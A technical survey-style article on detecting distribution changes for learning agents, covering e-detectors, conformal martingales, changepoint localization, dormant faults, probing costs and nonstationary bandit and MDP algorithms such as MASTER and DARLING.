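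In the basketball example, Shin and colleagues assumed that no game ends with a margin of more than 80 points and that the Cavaliers' average margin was −1 or worse before the change. A simple bet under these assumptions multiplies the stake by $1 + 0.005(X+1)$, where $X$ is the margin. A 20-point win multiplies it by 1.105 and a 20-point defeat by 0.905. Their actual bets also adapt to how much the margins vary. For an ARL of 1,000 games, the threshold is 1,000. A conventional detector would have needed either a model of the margins, whose mean and variance differed from season to season, or enough typical past games to set a threshold.

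The agent still has to choose what to bet on. If it had bet on the raw payoff, with $E = 1 + \lambda(X - 0.5)$, a 1 followed by a 0 would have multiplied the stake by $1 - \lambda^2/4$, a loss for any nonzero $\lambda$. An e-detector's false-alarm guarantee covers a very wide class of distributions, but it only detects changes that its bets can profit from.

Shin and colleagues' method also requires the agent to specify in advance which averages count as old and which as new. Saha and Ramdas removed this requirement with their non-partitioned e-detectors. For every candidate average $\theta$, the agent keeps a sum of bets against the claim that the average has been $\theta$ all along. It raises an alarm when the smallest of these sums reaches the threshold, because no constant average is then plausible. For a move whose win rate falls from 60% to 40%, the leading term of their delay bound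 at an ARL of 10,000 is 115 rounds, compared with 114 for an agent that knows both rates. The bound applies in the limit of a large ARL and a long stretch of play before the change, so the real delay at this ARL could be considerably longer.

### Betting on ranks

An agent can avoid even an assumption about averages by using only the order of the observations. This is the idea of conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed. The conformal p-value of the newest observation is its rank among all observations so far, as a fraction:

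$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : X_i < X_n\} + \lambda_n\,\#\{i \le n : X_i = X_n\}}{n}.$$

Here $\lambda_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If nothing has changed, the newest observation is equally likely to take any place in the order. The p-values are then independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the payoffs. The proof requires only that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable.

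Since the p-values are uniform, any nonnegative function $f(p)$ with an average of 1 from 0 to 1 is a fair bet. One example is $f(p) = 0.5\,p^{-0.5}$, which bets on low p-values. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value near 1 halves it. In this invented run, the agent starts betting after several hundred rounds, and payoffs fall after the third round of betting.

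| Round | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 4.34 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 1.67 | 7.23 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 18.1 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 22.6 |

If nothing has changed, the wealth is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next round equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore gives a PFA of at most 5%. In this example, the alarm comes at round 8.

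The agent can turn each observation into a number, called a score, and rank the scores instead of the raw payoffs. This is necessary for observations without a natural order, such as images, but the opening example shows that it can matter for plain payoffs too. Suppose the move has paid 0.5 a thousand times. If the agent ranks raw payoffs, a 0 gets a p-value near 0 and a 1 gets a p-value near 1. A common choice of bet is linear, $1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$ with $\epsilon$ between −1 and 1. With $\epsilon = 1$, a 0 halves the wealth and a 1 multiplies it by 1.5, so one of each leaves the agent with 75% of what it had, and the result is the same with $\epsilon = -1$. The p-values still average one half, so linear bets have no expected gain.

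If the score is instead the distance from 0.5, every new payoff ranks near the top. The linear bet with $\epsilon = 1$ then multiplies the wealth by almost 1.5 each round, so a bet that starts at the change reaches a wealth of 20 in eight rounds. The square-root bet from the table pays out on low ranks, so with this score it would halve the wealth each round. If the sign of the score were reversed, the most distant payoffs would rank lowest, and the square-root bet would reach 20 by the second new payoff at the latest.

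Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that no score can increase the KL divergence between the old and new distributions. A score preserves all of the divergence only if the likelihood ratio can be computed from the score. The raw payoff meets this condition because it is the observation itself. It is a weak score here because it puts the evidence at both ends of the ranking, and the linear bet uses only one end.

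### Why one long bet is slow

A fair bet usually loses money while nothing changes. The square-root bet has an average payout of 1, but this average includes rare large wins, and the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.19 per round on average. After 1,000 unchanged rounds, the wealth is typically around $e^{-193}$. The agent has to win back this loss before it can raise an alarm.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas used this effect to show that the original method's delay can be proportional to the time before the change. In their example, the bet loses 0.041 units of log wealth per round on average before the change and gains at most 0.459 units per round after it. Recovering the loss from $T$ rounds before the change therefore takes at least about $0.09\,T$ rounds. If the change comes after 10,000 rounds, that is about 900 rounds, and the true delay would be longer because few rounds after the change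 bring the maximum gain.

Vovk's CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions, which guarantee an ARL, compare the current wealth with its earlier values, so they don't have to recover old losses in the same way. Even so, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas found cases in which the delay is at least proportional to the square root of the ARL. For an ARL of a million, the square root is 1,000, while the natural logarithm is 13.8. In one of these cases, the method bets on high ranks, but the new observations cluster in the middle. The average rank stays at one half, as in the opening example, so the wealth has little chance of growing.

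Spreading the initial wealth over several different bets doesn't solve the problem either. During a long unchanged period, the bet that loses most slowly ends up with nearly all the remaining wealth, and it may be the wrong bet for the change that comes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore start a fresh spread of bets at every round. For an ARL guarantee, every new spread gets a stake of 1, as in an e-detector. For a PFA guarantee, the stakes may sum to at most 1, so later bets must start with less. Their stake for round $k$ is roughly $1/(k(\log k)^2)$. After a change at round $T$, the bets that start at the right moment have to grow by an extra factor of about $T(\log T)^2$, which takes about $(\log T)/D$ rounds, ignoring smaller terms, where $D$ is the KL divergence.

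They also let the agent learn a score as it goes along. The method divides the stream into short blocks and makes a histogram of the ranks in each. In the next block, it reorders the ranks so that the recently common ones are at the top, and bets on high ranks. In the opening example, a fine enough histogram would have tall bars at both ends after the change. The reordering would move both to the top, so the agent would win on both 0s and 1s.

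The histogram may use only earlier ranks, not earlier observations. Suppose the score were 1 for a value that has not occurred before and 0 otherwise. With continuous data, every new observation would get the top rank even if nothing had changed, and the false-alarm guarantee would fail.

With both improvements, the delay is approximately $\log T/D$ under a PFA limit and $\log(\mathrm{ARL})/D$ under an ARL limit, for any pair of distributions with a positive, finite KL divergence. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that no detector can improve on these leading terms for late changes under the same kind of false-alarm limit. An agent that knows neither distribution can therefore achieve, in the limit, the same logarithmic delay as an agent that knows both.

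The learned score gets near this limit only when the required ARL is extremely large. The published schedule uses a histogram with a single bar, which leaves the ranks unchanged, until the natural logarithm of the required ARL reaches 256, an ARL of about $10^{111}$. A designer could use more bars without losing the false-alarm guarantee, but the delay theorem would not cover that choice.

The simulations tested restarting without learned scores. The observations were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean rose from 0 to 1.2 after $T$ rounds. The PFA limit was 5%, and the bet was a steeper version of the one above, $0.15\,p^{-0.85}$. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas ran 50 simulations for each $T$ and watched each stream for another $5T$ rounds.

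| Unchanged rounds $T$ | Detected without restarts | Detected with restarts | Median delay with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | no detection |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

Without restarts, the detector missed every change in these settings, even with 10,000 rounds to find it. With restarts, the median delay hardly depended on $T$ but was still more than three times the leading term, which is about 11 rounds for $T$ = 2,000. The restarted detector was also more conservative than required, with one false alarm in 1,000 unchanged streams of 2,000 rounds, where the limit was 50.

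### Changes that come too early

The restarted detector missed 72% of changes at $T$ = 250, which suggests a further difficulty. New observations join the ranking, so later ones are increasingly ranked against other new observations instead of the old ones. If the agent doesn't detect the change soon, the new payoffs begin to look normal and the evidence of a change weakens.

Part of this problem is unavoidable, because a few observations from the old distribution may not be enough to rule out that all the data came from the new one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that if the change-point stays fixed, no detector with a PFA limit that holds for every distribution is certain to eventually detect every change. When the new distribution is very similar to the old one, the chance of an alarm is hardly higher than the PFA limit, however long the agent waits. An agent that joins a game shortly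 before its rules change may therefore never detect the change.

If the agent has data from a period it knows to be normal, it can keep new observations from contaminating the ranking by comparing each new score with that fixed reference set. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) takes this approach. A finite reference set is slightly unrepresentative, so the method deducts an allowance for the possible error from each bet. With 1,000 reference observations and 95% confidence in the set, the margin of error is about 0.043. The theory guarantees detection only if the change moves the average rank away from one half by more than this margin. It would give no guarantee for raw payoffs in the opening example, where the average rank doesn't move.

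Liu and colleagues also start new bets at every round, with stakes that add up to 1. In one simulated test, the mean of a bell curve rose by one standard deviation. An earlier method with a fixed reference set but no restarts had a median delay of 24 rounds if the shift came immediately and 216 if it came after 4,000 rounds. The restarted method caught 90% of those late shifts within 72 rounds, while the earlier method took 245 rounds to catch the same share. In another test, a stream of clean photographs gave way to corrupted ones after 8,000 images, and the monitor tracked an image classifier's uncertainty about each image. The median delay was 51 images with restarts and 245 without.

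### Working out when the change happened

An alarm comes an unknown number of rounds after the change, so the agent still has to decide which of its experience is out of date. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) constructs a set of rounds that contains the change-point with a chosen level of confidence.

The method tests every candidate round $t$ in two ways. If the change came later than $t$, the observations from $t$ to the alarm are a mixture of old and new, so a bet on their ranks should make money. If the change came earlier, the observations before $t$ are a mixture, so a bet on their ranks in reverse order from $t$ should make money. The confidence set keeps the rounds for which neither bet has won more than a threshold. This threshold depends on the chance that the detector would still have been running at round $t$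 if there had been no change. For detectors based on conformal p-values, this chance doesn't depend on the real data, so a simulation with random numbers can estimate it.

If an alarm comes after a real change, the set is guaranteed to contain the change-point at least 90% of the time, with a 5% error allowance for each test. If the detector also has a PFA limit, a slightly weaker guarantee covers false alarms too. An earlier result by the same two researchers shows that covering false alarms is impossible for detectors with only an ARL limit.

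Saha and Ramdas tried the method on a stream of handwritten digits that switched from 3s to 7s at observation 400. The 90% confidence set ran from 395 to 400. When the stream went from 80% 3s to 80% 7s, the set ran from 396 to 407. In another stream, red wines replaced white ones at observation 400, and the score was the error of a model trained only on white wines to predict quality. A one-sided test identified the first 386 wines as white with 90% confidence.

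An agent could safely learn the new game from rounds after the last candidate in such a set, and keep what it learned from rounds before the first candidate in case the old rules return. A poor score doesn't invalidate the set, but it can make it too wide to be useful. The theorems that limit the set's size require the probability that a new observation's score exceeds an old one's to differ from one half. Raw payoffs in the opening example don't meet this condition, but their distance from 0.5 does.

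### Ignoring changes that do no harm

A detector that reacts to any change will also react to harmless ones. In the predator's game, the prey might start spending more time in the left half of the grid. The predator then sees different states, but if it already knows how to hunt there, it has no reason to relearn anything. It would have a reason to relearn if catches in the left half stopped earning points.

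*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that separates such cases for models that predict an outcome from inputs. Its example is a hospital tool that predicts the risk of sepsis from a patient's age. A moderate shift towards young adults, whose risk the model predicts well, needs no alarm, but a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children does, because the same age now implies a different risk.

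WATCH runs two conformal martingales at once. One monitors only the inputs, and the other is the main monitor. When the input monitor detects a shift, the main monitor starts giving more weight to past cases whose inputs have become more common. It uses these weights to rank the model's prediction errors. If the weights fully account for the shift in inputs, the weighted p-values remain uniform and the bets gain nothing. An alarm from the main monitor alone suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If the input monitor has also detected a shift, the likely cause of the alarm is a shift in inputs too extreme for the weights to correct.

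In a test on survey data about medical spending, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift after 500 of 3,000 cases. An unweighted conformal monitor raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH adapted and stayed below its threshold on average. In an image test, WATCH raised no alarm for mild or moderate brightness changes but did raise one at the most severe level, when only 30% of the images were still clean.

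Prinster and colleagues compared detection delays on three datasets for harmful changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. With a false-alarm probability of 1%, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the change, while a betting test that tracked how often the model's prediction intervals missed needed 537 to 803. The difference was much smaller under an ARL of 20,000. On bicycle rental data, WATCH needed 156 cases and the best alternative needed 154. Unweighted conformal monitors were about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the benefit of the weights is that they avoid unnecessary alarms.

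### When rounds depend on one another

Conformal p-values are uniform only if every ordering of the observations is equally probable, which is usually not true of observations from a game. Suppose a game has two positions, one that gives a reward of 1 every round and one that gives 0. Each round, the player has a 1% chance of moving to the other position. These rules never change. If the player spends the first 100 rounds in the good position and then moves, the first 0 ranks below everything before it, and the next few 0s tie only with one another. With the square-root bet, a stake of 1 placed at the move grows to more than 10,000 within eleven rounds if the player stays in the bad position that long, which happens about 90% of the time. A detector with a nominal ARL of 10,000 would then give a false alarm by round 111.

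The other rank-based methods have the same weakness. Saha and Ramdas' confidence sets allow dependence between the old and new stretches of data, but the observations within each stretch must be exchangeable. Liu and colleagues assume that new observations come independently from the same distribution as the reference set. WATCH allows observations to depend on which values have occurred before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues left this condition out of the first four versions of the WATCH paper and added it after finding a counterexample with three observations. In the two-position game the order matters, because the next payoff depends mainly on the last one. Kernel distances have a similar problem. A recent window from the bad position looks nothing like an older one from the good position, so a threshold set for independent data would be too low.

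E-detectors can still work when observations are dependent if each bet is fair given everything that has happened so far. In the two-position game, the agent could bet on moves between positions instead of on payoffs. Suppose it assumes that the chance of a move is at most 2% in any round, whatever came before. A bet that multiplies the stake by 10.8 after a move and by 0.8 otherwise has an expected payout of at most 1 per unit staked, so the ARL guarantee holds despite the long runs of equal payoffs. In an MDP, the agent can bet in the same way on any event whose probability it can bound from above given the current state and action. Saha and Ramdas also constructed e-detectors for a two-state process like this one when the probabilities of moving are unknown both before and after the change.

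The ARL guarantee of Shin and colleagues holds even if an opponent watches the game and chooses when to change and what to change to. Their delay analysis generally assumes that observations after the change are independent of those before it, so it gives less assurance about how quickly the agent would detect such an opponent's change.

Another option is to rank whole matches instead of rounds. If every match starts afresh and all players follow fixed policies, the final scores are exchangeable and the conformal guarantees apply again. However, data arrive much more slowly, so a delay of ten matches with 200 rounds each is 2,000 rounds. The guarantees fail while the agent is still learning, because its scores drift from match to match even if the game stays the same.

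## Theory: an agent sees only the changes its own actions reveal

The detectors described so far receive a stream of observations regardless of what the agent does. In a game, the agent's moves determine what it observes. Suppose catches in the left half of the predator's grid stop earning points, but the predator has learned to drive its prey to the right and always catches it there. Its score, the states it passes through and the prey's moves stay the same, so it has no evidence of the change. The change will matter only if the predator has to hunt on the left, and by then it may be too late to relearn.

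### Changes that leave no trace

Nguyen and Huynh define such a dormant change by comparing two distributions. Let $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}_{\text{old},n}$ be the distribution of everything an agent with policy $\pi$ observes up to time $n$ if nothing has changed, and $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}_{\text{new},n}$ the same distribution if the change has happened. The change is dormant under $\pi$ if

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi}_{\text{old},n} = \mathbb{P}^{\pi}_{\text{new},n}$$

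for every $n$ up to the moment when the agent needs to know. Their definition concerns changes in transitions, but it works for payoffs too if the record includes them.

A detector that only observes the record cannot find a dormant change, because the record has the same distribution with the change as without it (the KL divergence is zero). Whether the detector has raised an alarm by time $n$ depends only on the record up to $n$, so the probability of an alarm is also the same in both cases. A detector with a false-alarm probability of 5% will therefore raise an alarm on at most 5% of the changed streams, and more data or a better statistic would not help.

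A change is dormant if the policy never takes an action in a state where that action's effect has changed. The probability of a record is the product of the probability that the policy picks each action and the probability of each state that follows. The change alters only the probabilities of states that follow actions the policy never takes, so the probability of the record stays the same. For example, a fault that halves a motor's force turns a command of 10 into 5 but leaves a command of 0 unchanged, so a policy that always commands 0 never reveals the fault.

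Another policy might reveal the same change at its first step, so the agent has to act differently to find it. Most neglected parts of a game are not completely invisible. If the policy touches the changed part in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds, the evidence per round is $\varepsilon D$ instead of $D$, and the approximate delay rises from $\log\gamma/D$ to

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{\varepsilon D}.$$

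### Looking for a hidden fault

Nguyen and Huynh built Evidence-Gated Matched-Pulse Transport (EG-MPT), a method for finding dormant faults in machines. In their set-up, a robot does a task that uses one of its motors. At an unknown time, one of the idle motors may lose part of its strength. Later the robot gets a new task that may need that motor. Until then it can run a few tests, without knowing which task is coming.

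Each test, or probe, sends a short series of commands to one motor. The method compares the response with two predictions from a model, one for a healthy motor and one for a motor at a reference strength of 35%. If $r$ is the observed response minus the healthy prediction, and $h$ is the faulty prediction minus the healthy one, the score is

$$S = \frac{\langle r, h\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

An agent can measure how far a response has moved from its healthy value toward the value a reference fault would produce. Suppose a joint would turn by 10 degrees with a healthy motor and by 3.5 degrees with the reference fault. If it turns by 5 degrees, the response has moved 77% of the way from healthy to faulty. If movement is proportional to strength, the motor has half its strength left.

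To find the faulty motor, EG-MPT sorts this score into one of five bins. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each motor is faulty, based on how often each bin occurred under each possible fault in earlier calibration runs. Next, it chooses the probe expected to most reduce the risk to future tasks relative to the resources it uses. To estimate a motor's remaining strength, the method uses the exact score, but only when the score's bin is more probable for a fault in that motor than for a healthy robot. The search for the faulty motor never uses the strength estimate, so Nguyen and Huynh could prove that errors in the estimate cannot affect which motor the method identifies as faulty or when it raises the alarm.

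In the main experiments, the robot may run up to two more tests after an alarm. It then multiplies its commands to each motor by $\mathbb{E}[G]/\mathbb{E}[G^2]$, where $G$ is that motor's uncertain strength. If a motor is certain to be at half strength, the robot doubles the commands. If half strength and full strength are equally likely, it multiplies them by only 1.2.

The last step is to decide whether to trust the correction. For each possible task, the method predicts a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. It deploys the corrected policy only if $\mu - 3\sigma$ is at least 0.85, where 1 is a perfect score, and otherwise uses the original policy. The factor of 3 comes from Cantelli's inequality, by which any random quantity falls more than three standard deviations below its mean at most 10% of the time. A predicted mean score of 0.95 would pass with a standard deviation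 of 0.02 but fail with one of 0.05.

The main test used six simulated robots. In 80% of trials, one idle motor dropped to 35% strength after 10 to 20 rounds, and the new task arrived after 35 to 45 rounds. The robot could probe every five rounds, so it had about five probes between the motor fault and the new task. The alarm threshold was meant to keep false alarms to at most 5% of healthy trials. Seven other ways of choosing probes, including random choice, were tested with the same number of probes.

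| Robot | Motors that could be faulty | Faults detected by EG-MPT | Best of the other seven methods | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 88% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75% | 33.5% | 8.5% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77% | 30.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% | 8.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24% | 3.5% |

Detection gets worse as the number of places to look grows, since five probes can't cover sixteen motors. It improves when the agent has time for more probes. In a separate test on the four robots with the most motors, EG-MPT detected 20% of faults with two probes after the change, 48% with four and 69% with six.

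Better detection did not always lead to higher scores. On Hopper, EG-MPT detected as many faults as the best competing methods, but its better strength estimates raised the average score from 0.892 to 0.994. On Ant, a method that detected only 6% of the faults got the best score, 0.977, while EG-MPT scored 0.973. Each future task needed only one motor, so an undetected fault often did no harm.

The decision to deploy failed more often than the 10% limit allows. On four of the robots, the actual score fell below the promised minimum in 15% of cases. On two other walking simulations, with fault strengths that the calibration had not covered, it fell below the minimum in 27% of cases. The limit holds only if the model's predictions are well calibrated. When Nguyen and Huynh tried uncalibrated strengths on four of the original robots, EG-MPT corrected faulty robots better than the competing methods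 did. But its total regret, including healthy trials, was higher than that of the best competing method at every strength tested.

The method also depends on a roughly proportional response. A simulated battery pack did not respond that way, and EG-MPT produced wrong estimates with high confidence. In an inventory simulation, where an unreliable supplier took the place of a weak motor, EG-MPT wrongly signaled that it was ready in 4% to 8% of cases, compared with about 1% or less for the best alternative.

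A player in an ordinary game has much less information than EG-MPT, which uses a list of the parts that can fail and a rough description of what a fault looks like, and assumes that at most one part has failed. EG-MPT also starts every probe from a saved position, whereas a player who tries an odd move in a live match usually can't undo it.

### What probing costs

A bandit with two options shows the basic trade-off. Each option gives 1 or 0 points per round. The favoured option averages 0.5, and the neglected one averages 0.4 until it rises to 0.6. An agent that always takes the favoured option will never discover the rise, and from then on it loses 0.1 points per round on average.

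Good learning algorithms keep trying the weaker option, but less and less often. In the long run, an efficient algorithm needs about $\log t/0.020$ samples of it in $t$ rounds, where 0.020 is the KL divergence between average payoffs of 0.4 and 0.5. That is about 540 samples in the first 50,000 rounds, and then roughly one every 1,000 rounds. Huang and colleagues point out that sampling the weaker option so rarely keeps regret low while nothing changes, but makes a later improvement in that option hard to notice.

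Suppose the agent instead sets aside one round in 20 for probing and divides these rounds equally between the two options. It then samples the neglected option once every 40 rounds. A rise from 40% to 60% has the same KL divergence, 0.081, as the fall from 60% to 40% in the earlier examples. For an ARL of 10,000 samples, the formula again gives a delay of about 114 samples, which take about 4,500 rounds. The exact calculation for CUSUM gives a delay of 75 samples, or 3,000 rounds.

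Before the change, the agent loses an average of 0.1 points each time it probes the neglected option, or 2.5 points per 1,000 rounds. After the change, an agent that hasn't noticed it loses 100 points per 1,000 rounds. In a game of 100,000 rounds with the change halfway through, the probing agent loses about 125 points to probing before the change, 445 while it waits for the alarm, and 115 to probing afterwards. The total is about 685 points, ignoring false alarms and relearning, compared with 5,000 for an agent that never probes. If no change comes, the probing agent loses 250 points and gains nothing from probing. If the change comes in the last 4,500 rounds, the alarm will usually be too late to help.

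The agent could also probe at another rate. If it spends a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $T$ rounds on the neglected option and there are $N$ such changes, its loss is roughly

$$0.1\left(\varepsilon T + \frac{114\,N}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The first term is the loss from probing and the second is the loss from delay. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{114N/T}$, and the total loss is then $0.2\sqrt{114\,NT}$. For one change in 100,000 rounds, the best probing rate is about one round in 30. To calculate this rate, the agent needs an estimate of $N$, which it usually doesn't have. The square root of $NT$ also appears in the general theory.

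### Restarting after an alarm

A detection-and-restart algorithm pairs an ordinary learner with a change detector and restarts the learner after each alarm. An early example is Monitored UCB (M-UCB), which Yang Cao and colleagues proposed in 2018. Its learner is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which picks the option with the highest plausible payoff given the data so far. For each option, M-UCB compares the average payoffs in two adjacent windows of samples and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold.

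The right window length depends on the size of the change. With 100 samples in each half of the window, a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 is nearly three standard deviations of the difference between the two averages. A rise from 0.4 to 0.45 is only about 0.7 standard deviations and would usually be mistaken for chance. To choose a good window for M-UCB, the designer therefore needs to know something about the number or size of the changes.

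Huang and colleagues designed a modular procedure that avoids this requirement and works with many learners and detectors. It tries every option once at regular intervals and follows the learner in the remaining rounds. The example uses this schedule with two options and a probing rate of 5%. The detector may use every payoff, but the learner never receives the results of the probes, so the probes can't disturb the data that the learner's regret guarantee depends on. When the detector flags a change in any option, the procedure discards the data on all options.

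If the learner's regret on an unchanging bandit with $A$ options grows as $\sqrt{AT\log T}$, the whole procedure's regret with $N$ changes grows as $\sqrt{ANT\log T}$. The extra $N$ under the square root appears because the learner has to learn the game again after each change. The changes divide the $T$ rounds into $N+1$ stretches. If these are equally long, each adds regret of about $\sqrt{AT/(N+1)}$, ignoring the logarithm, for a total of $\sqrt{AT(N+1)}$. The guarantee holds when changes are far enough apart for the detector to catch each one.

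Huang and colleagues also proved that for every algorithm there is some bandit on which its regret is at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{27}\sqrt{(A-1)\,T\,(N+1)},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the payoffs. The bandits in the proof all change at the same known times, so the bound applies even to an agent that knows the schedule. In the worst case, then, not knowing when changes will come adds at most a logarithmic factor to the growth of regret, as long as the changes are far enough apart.

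When the gaps between options have a fixed size, the proved lower bound grows only with the logarithm of $T$, and Huang and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can reach it. The example above supports their suspicion, because an agent that tries the neglected option only a logarithmic number of times can't collect 114 samples of it soon after a change.

### MASTER and the problem with its test

Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo proposed MASTER in 2021 to solve the problem for both bandits and MDPs, without any knowledge of the changes. It runs copies of a learner for different lengths of time, on a random schedule, and checks whether the results are worse than the learner's regret guarantee allows in an unchanging world. It doesn't test payoffs or transitions directly.

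The allowance is so generous that the test hardly ever fires. It is proportional to the learner's guaranteed average regret multiplied by

$$6\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\log(T/\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. For $T$ = 50,000 and $\delta$ = 1%, the multiplier is about 1,500. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the guaranteed average regret after $t$ rounds is $1/\sqrt{t}$, the allowance stays above 1 for more than two million rounds. Until then, not even a drop from the best possible payoff to the worst would count as a violation.

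Huang and colleagues cite a calculation that MASTER's test can't trigger in a bandit game of fewer than 143 billion rounds. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) applies the same reasoning to MDPs with finitely many states and finds a minimum of $1.442\times10^{19}$ episodes, which would take more than 450,000 years at a million episodes per second.

They also found an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. At the start of each block of play, random draws decide when copies of the learner will run. A later step in the proof treats these draws as independent of whether the block is still going at a given moment. But the copies take part in the tests that can end the block, so its still going is evidence about which copies have run. Similarly, if coin flips decide when inspectors visit a factory, and the factory shuts as soon as an inspector finds a fault, then a factory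 that is still open at noon has probably had fewer visits than usual.

Gerogiannis and colleagues see no easy repair, because dropping that condition from the proof still leaves the probabilities wrong. The error leaves MASTER's bound unproved but does not show that it is false. Even if the bound holds, it exceeds the lower bound they proved for such MDPs by a factor of $H$, the number of steps in an episode.

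### DARLING

Gerogiannis and colleagues' own algorithm, DARLING, extends the modular procedure to games with states. An ordinary learner plays most episodes. At regular intervals, DARLING plays a probing episode in which it chooses every action at random, and it uses the results only to detect changes.

For every combination of state, action and step, the algorithm keeps one list of rewards. It also keeps a list for each possible next state, with a 1 whenever that state followed and a 0 otherwise. A change in the rewards or the rules then changes the average of at least one list. A generalized likelihood ratio test checks each list as it grows, and any alarm restarts the learner and clears all the lists. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps there are $SAH(S+1)$ lists, so a game with ten states, two actions and five steps has 1,100.

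DARLING's regret grows as $\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is now the number of episodes. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. In their proof, they split the game into $N+1$ stretches and place one slightly better action in a tree of choices. In each stretch, that action may move to the part of the tree that the algorithm would have explored least.

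The upper bound assumes that changes are far enough apart to detect and that random play reaches every state at every step with at least some minimum probability. Many games fail the second assumption in practice. If a player must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row to reach a treasure room, random play gets there about once in a million episodes, so even DARLING's probes would almost never reveal a change inside the room.

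When there are too many states to list, DARLING assumes that rewards and transitions depend linearly on $d$ known features of each state and action. It then needs to probe only $d$ state-action pairs at each step, provided that their features are linearly independent and random play reaches them often enough. To detect rule changes, it monitors the average features of the next state, so it can miss a change that leaves all those averages the same, just as a detector that monitors only the average payoff misses a change in spread.

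The experiments covered ten simulated environments, half with a table of states and half with linear structure. Runs of 50,000 episodes had an average of about 9, 76 or 659 changes, and other runs had gradual drift. DARLING earned more total reward than every competing algorithm, including MASTER and those given the frequency of changes in advance. Gerogiannis and colleagues did not report how many changes it detected or how long detection took.

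The published settings make it doubtful that detection explains these results. The paper sets the probing frequency before the first restart to

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{\sqrt{SAH}}{2\sqrt{T}\,(\log T)^2}.$$

In the benchmark with ten states, two actions and five steps, this means one probing episode in every 5,236, or ten in the whole run, so no list can contain more than ten entries. At the stated threshold, the test needs at least 14 entries to detect a change, even if a payoff jumps from always 0 to always 1. With these settings, neither DARLING nor MASTER could have raised an alarm in that benchmark. Either the experiments used a higher probing rate than the paper gives, or DARLING's advantage there came from its learner.

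If random play visited the ten states evenly, collecting 14 samples of one state and action at a given step would take about 280 probing episodes. At this probing frequency, that means about 1.5 million episodes of play, so the theorem's assumption about the spacing of changes can't hold in a run of ordinary length, such as 50,000 episodes.

### Forgetting without an alarm

An agent can also adapt without detecting a change. A sliding-window learner uses only its most recent observations. A discounting learner keeps all its observations but gives each one less weight as it ages. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per round, for example, an observation from 10,000 rounds ago has about 37% of its original weight.

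Unlike detection, this approach needs no threshold, and a chance streak can't trigger a restart that throws away good data. Gradual drift causes no special difficulty, and the learner keeps adapting even if changes come too close together for a detector to separate.

Forgetting helps an agent notice a change in a neglected option only if it leads the agent to try that option again. A learner such as UCB does this because it becomes uncertain about an option once its old samples have faded, so forgetting acts as a form of probing. An agent that forgot but never explored would still miss the change.

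This repeated relearning loses points. With a window of 10,000 rounds, an efficient learner would need roughly 460 samples of the neglected option per window to stay confident that it is worse. Each sample loses 0.1 points, so the learner would lose about 46 points per 10,000 rounds, compared with 25 for the probing schedule above. A longer window reduces this loss but keeps outdated payoffs for longer. As Huang and colleagues note, the best window or discount factor depends on how many changes will occur.

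### Changes that need no response

*Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Joe Suk and Samory Kpotufe, 2022) raises a different objection to detection. If the neglected option rises from 0.4 to 0.45, the favoured one is still the best at 0.5. An algorithm that restarts after every detectable change would discard what it has learned for no benefit.

They therefore count only significant shifts. Let $\delta_t(a)$ be the gap between option $a$ and the best option in round $t$, and let $K$ be the number of options. Option $a$ has become unsafe if, over some interval from $s_1$ to $s_2$ since the last significant shift,

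$$\sum_{t=s_1}^{s_2}\delta_t(a) \;\ge\; \sqrt{K\,(s_2-s_1)}.$$

A new significant shift occurs only when every option has become unsafe. As long as one option remains safe, the agent could have kept playing it without losing more than it would lose by learning from scratch.

In the two-option example, the neglected option becomes unsafe early on, when it is 0.1 below the favoured one. Once the neglected option rises to 0.6, the favoured one is 0.1 below it and becomes unsafe after about 200 rounds. If the neglected option rose only to 0.51, the favoured one would take about 20,000 rounds to become unsafe, and a rise that reversed before then would not count.

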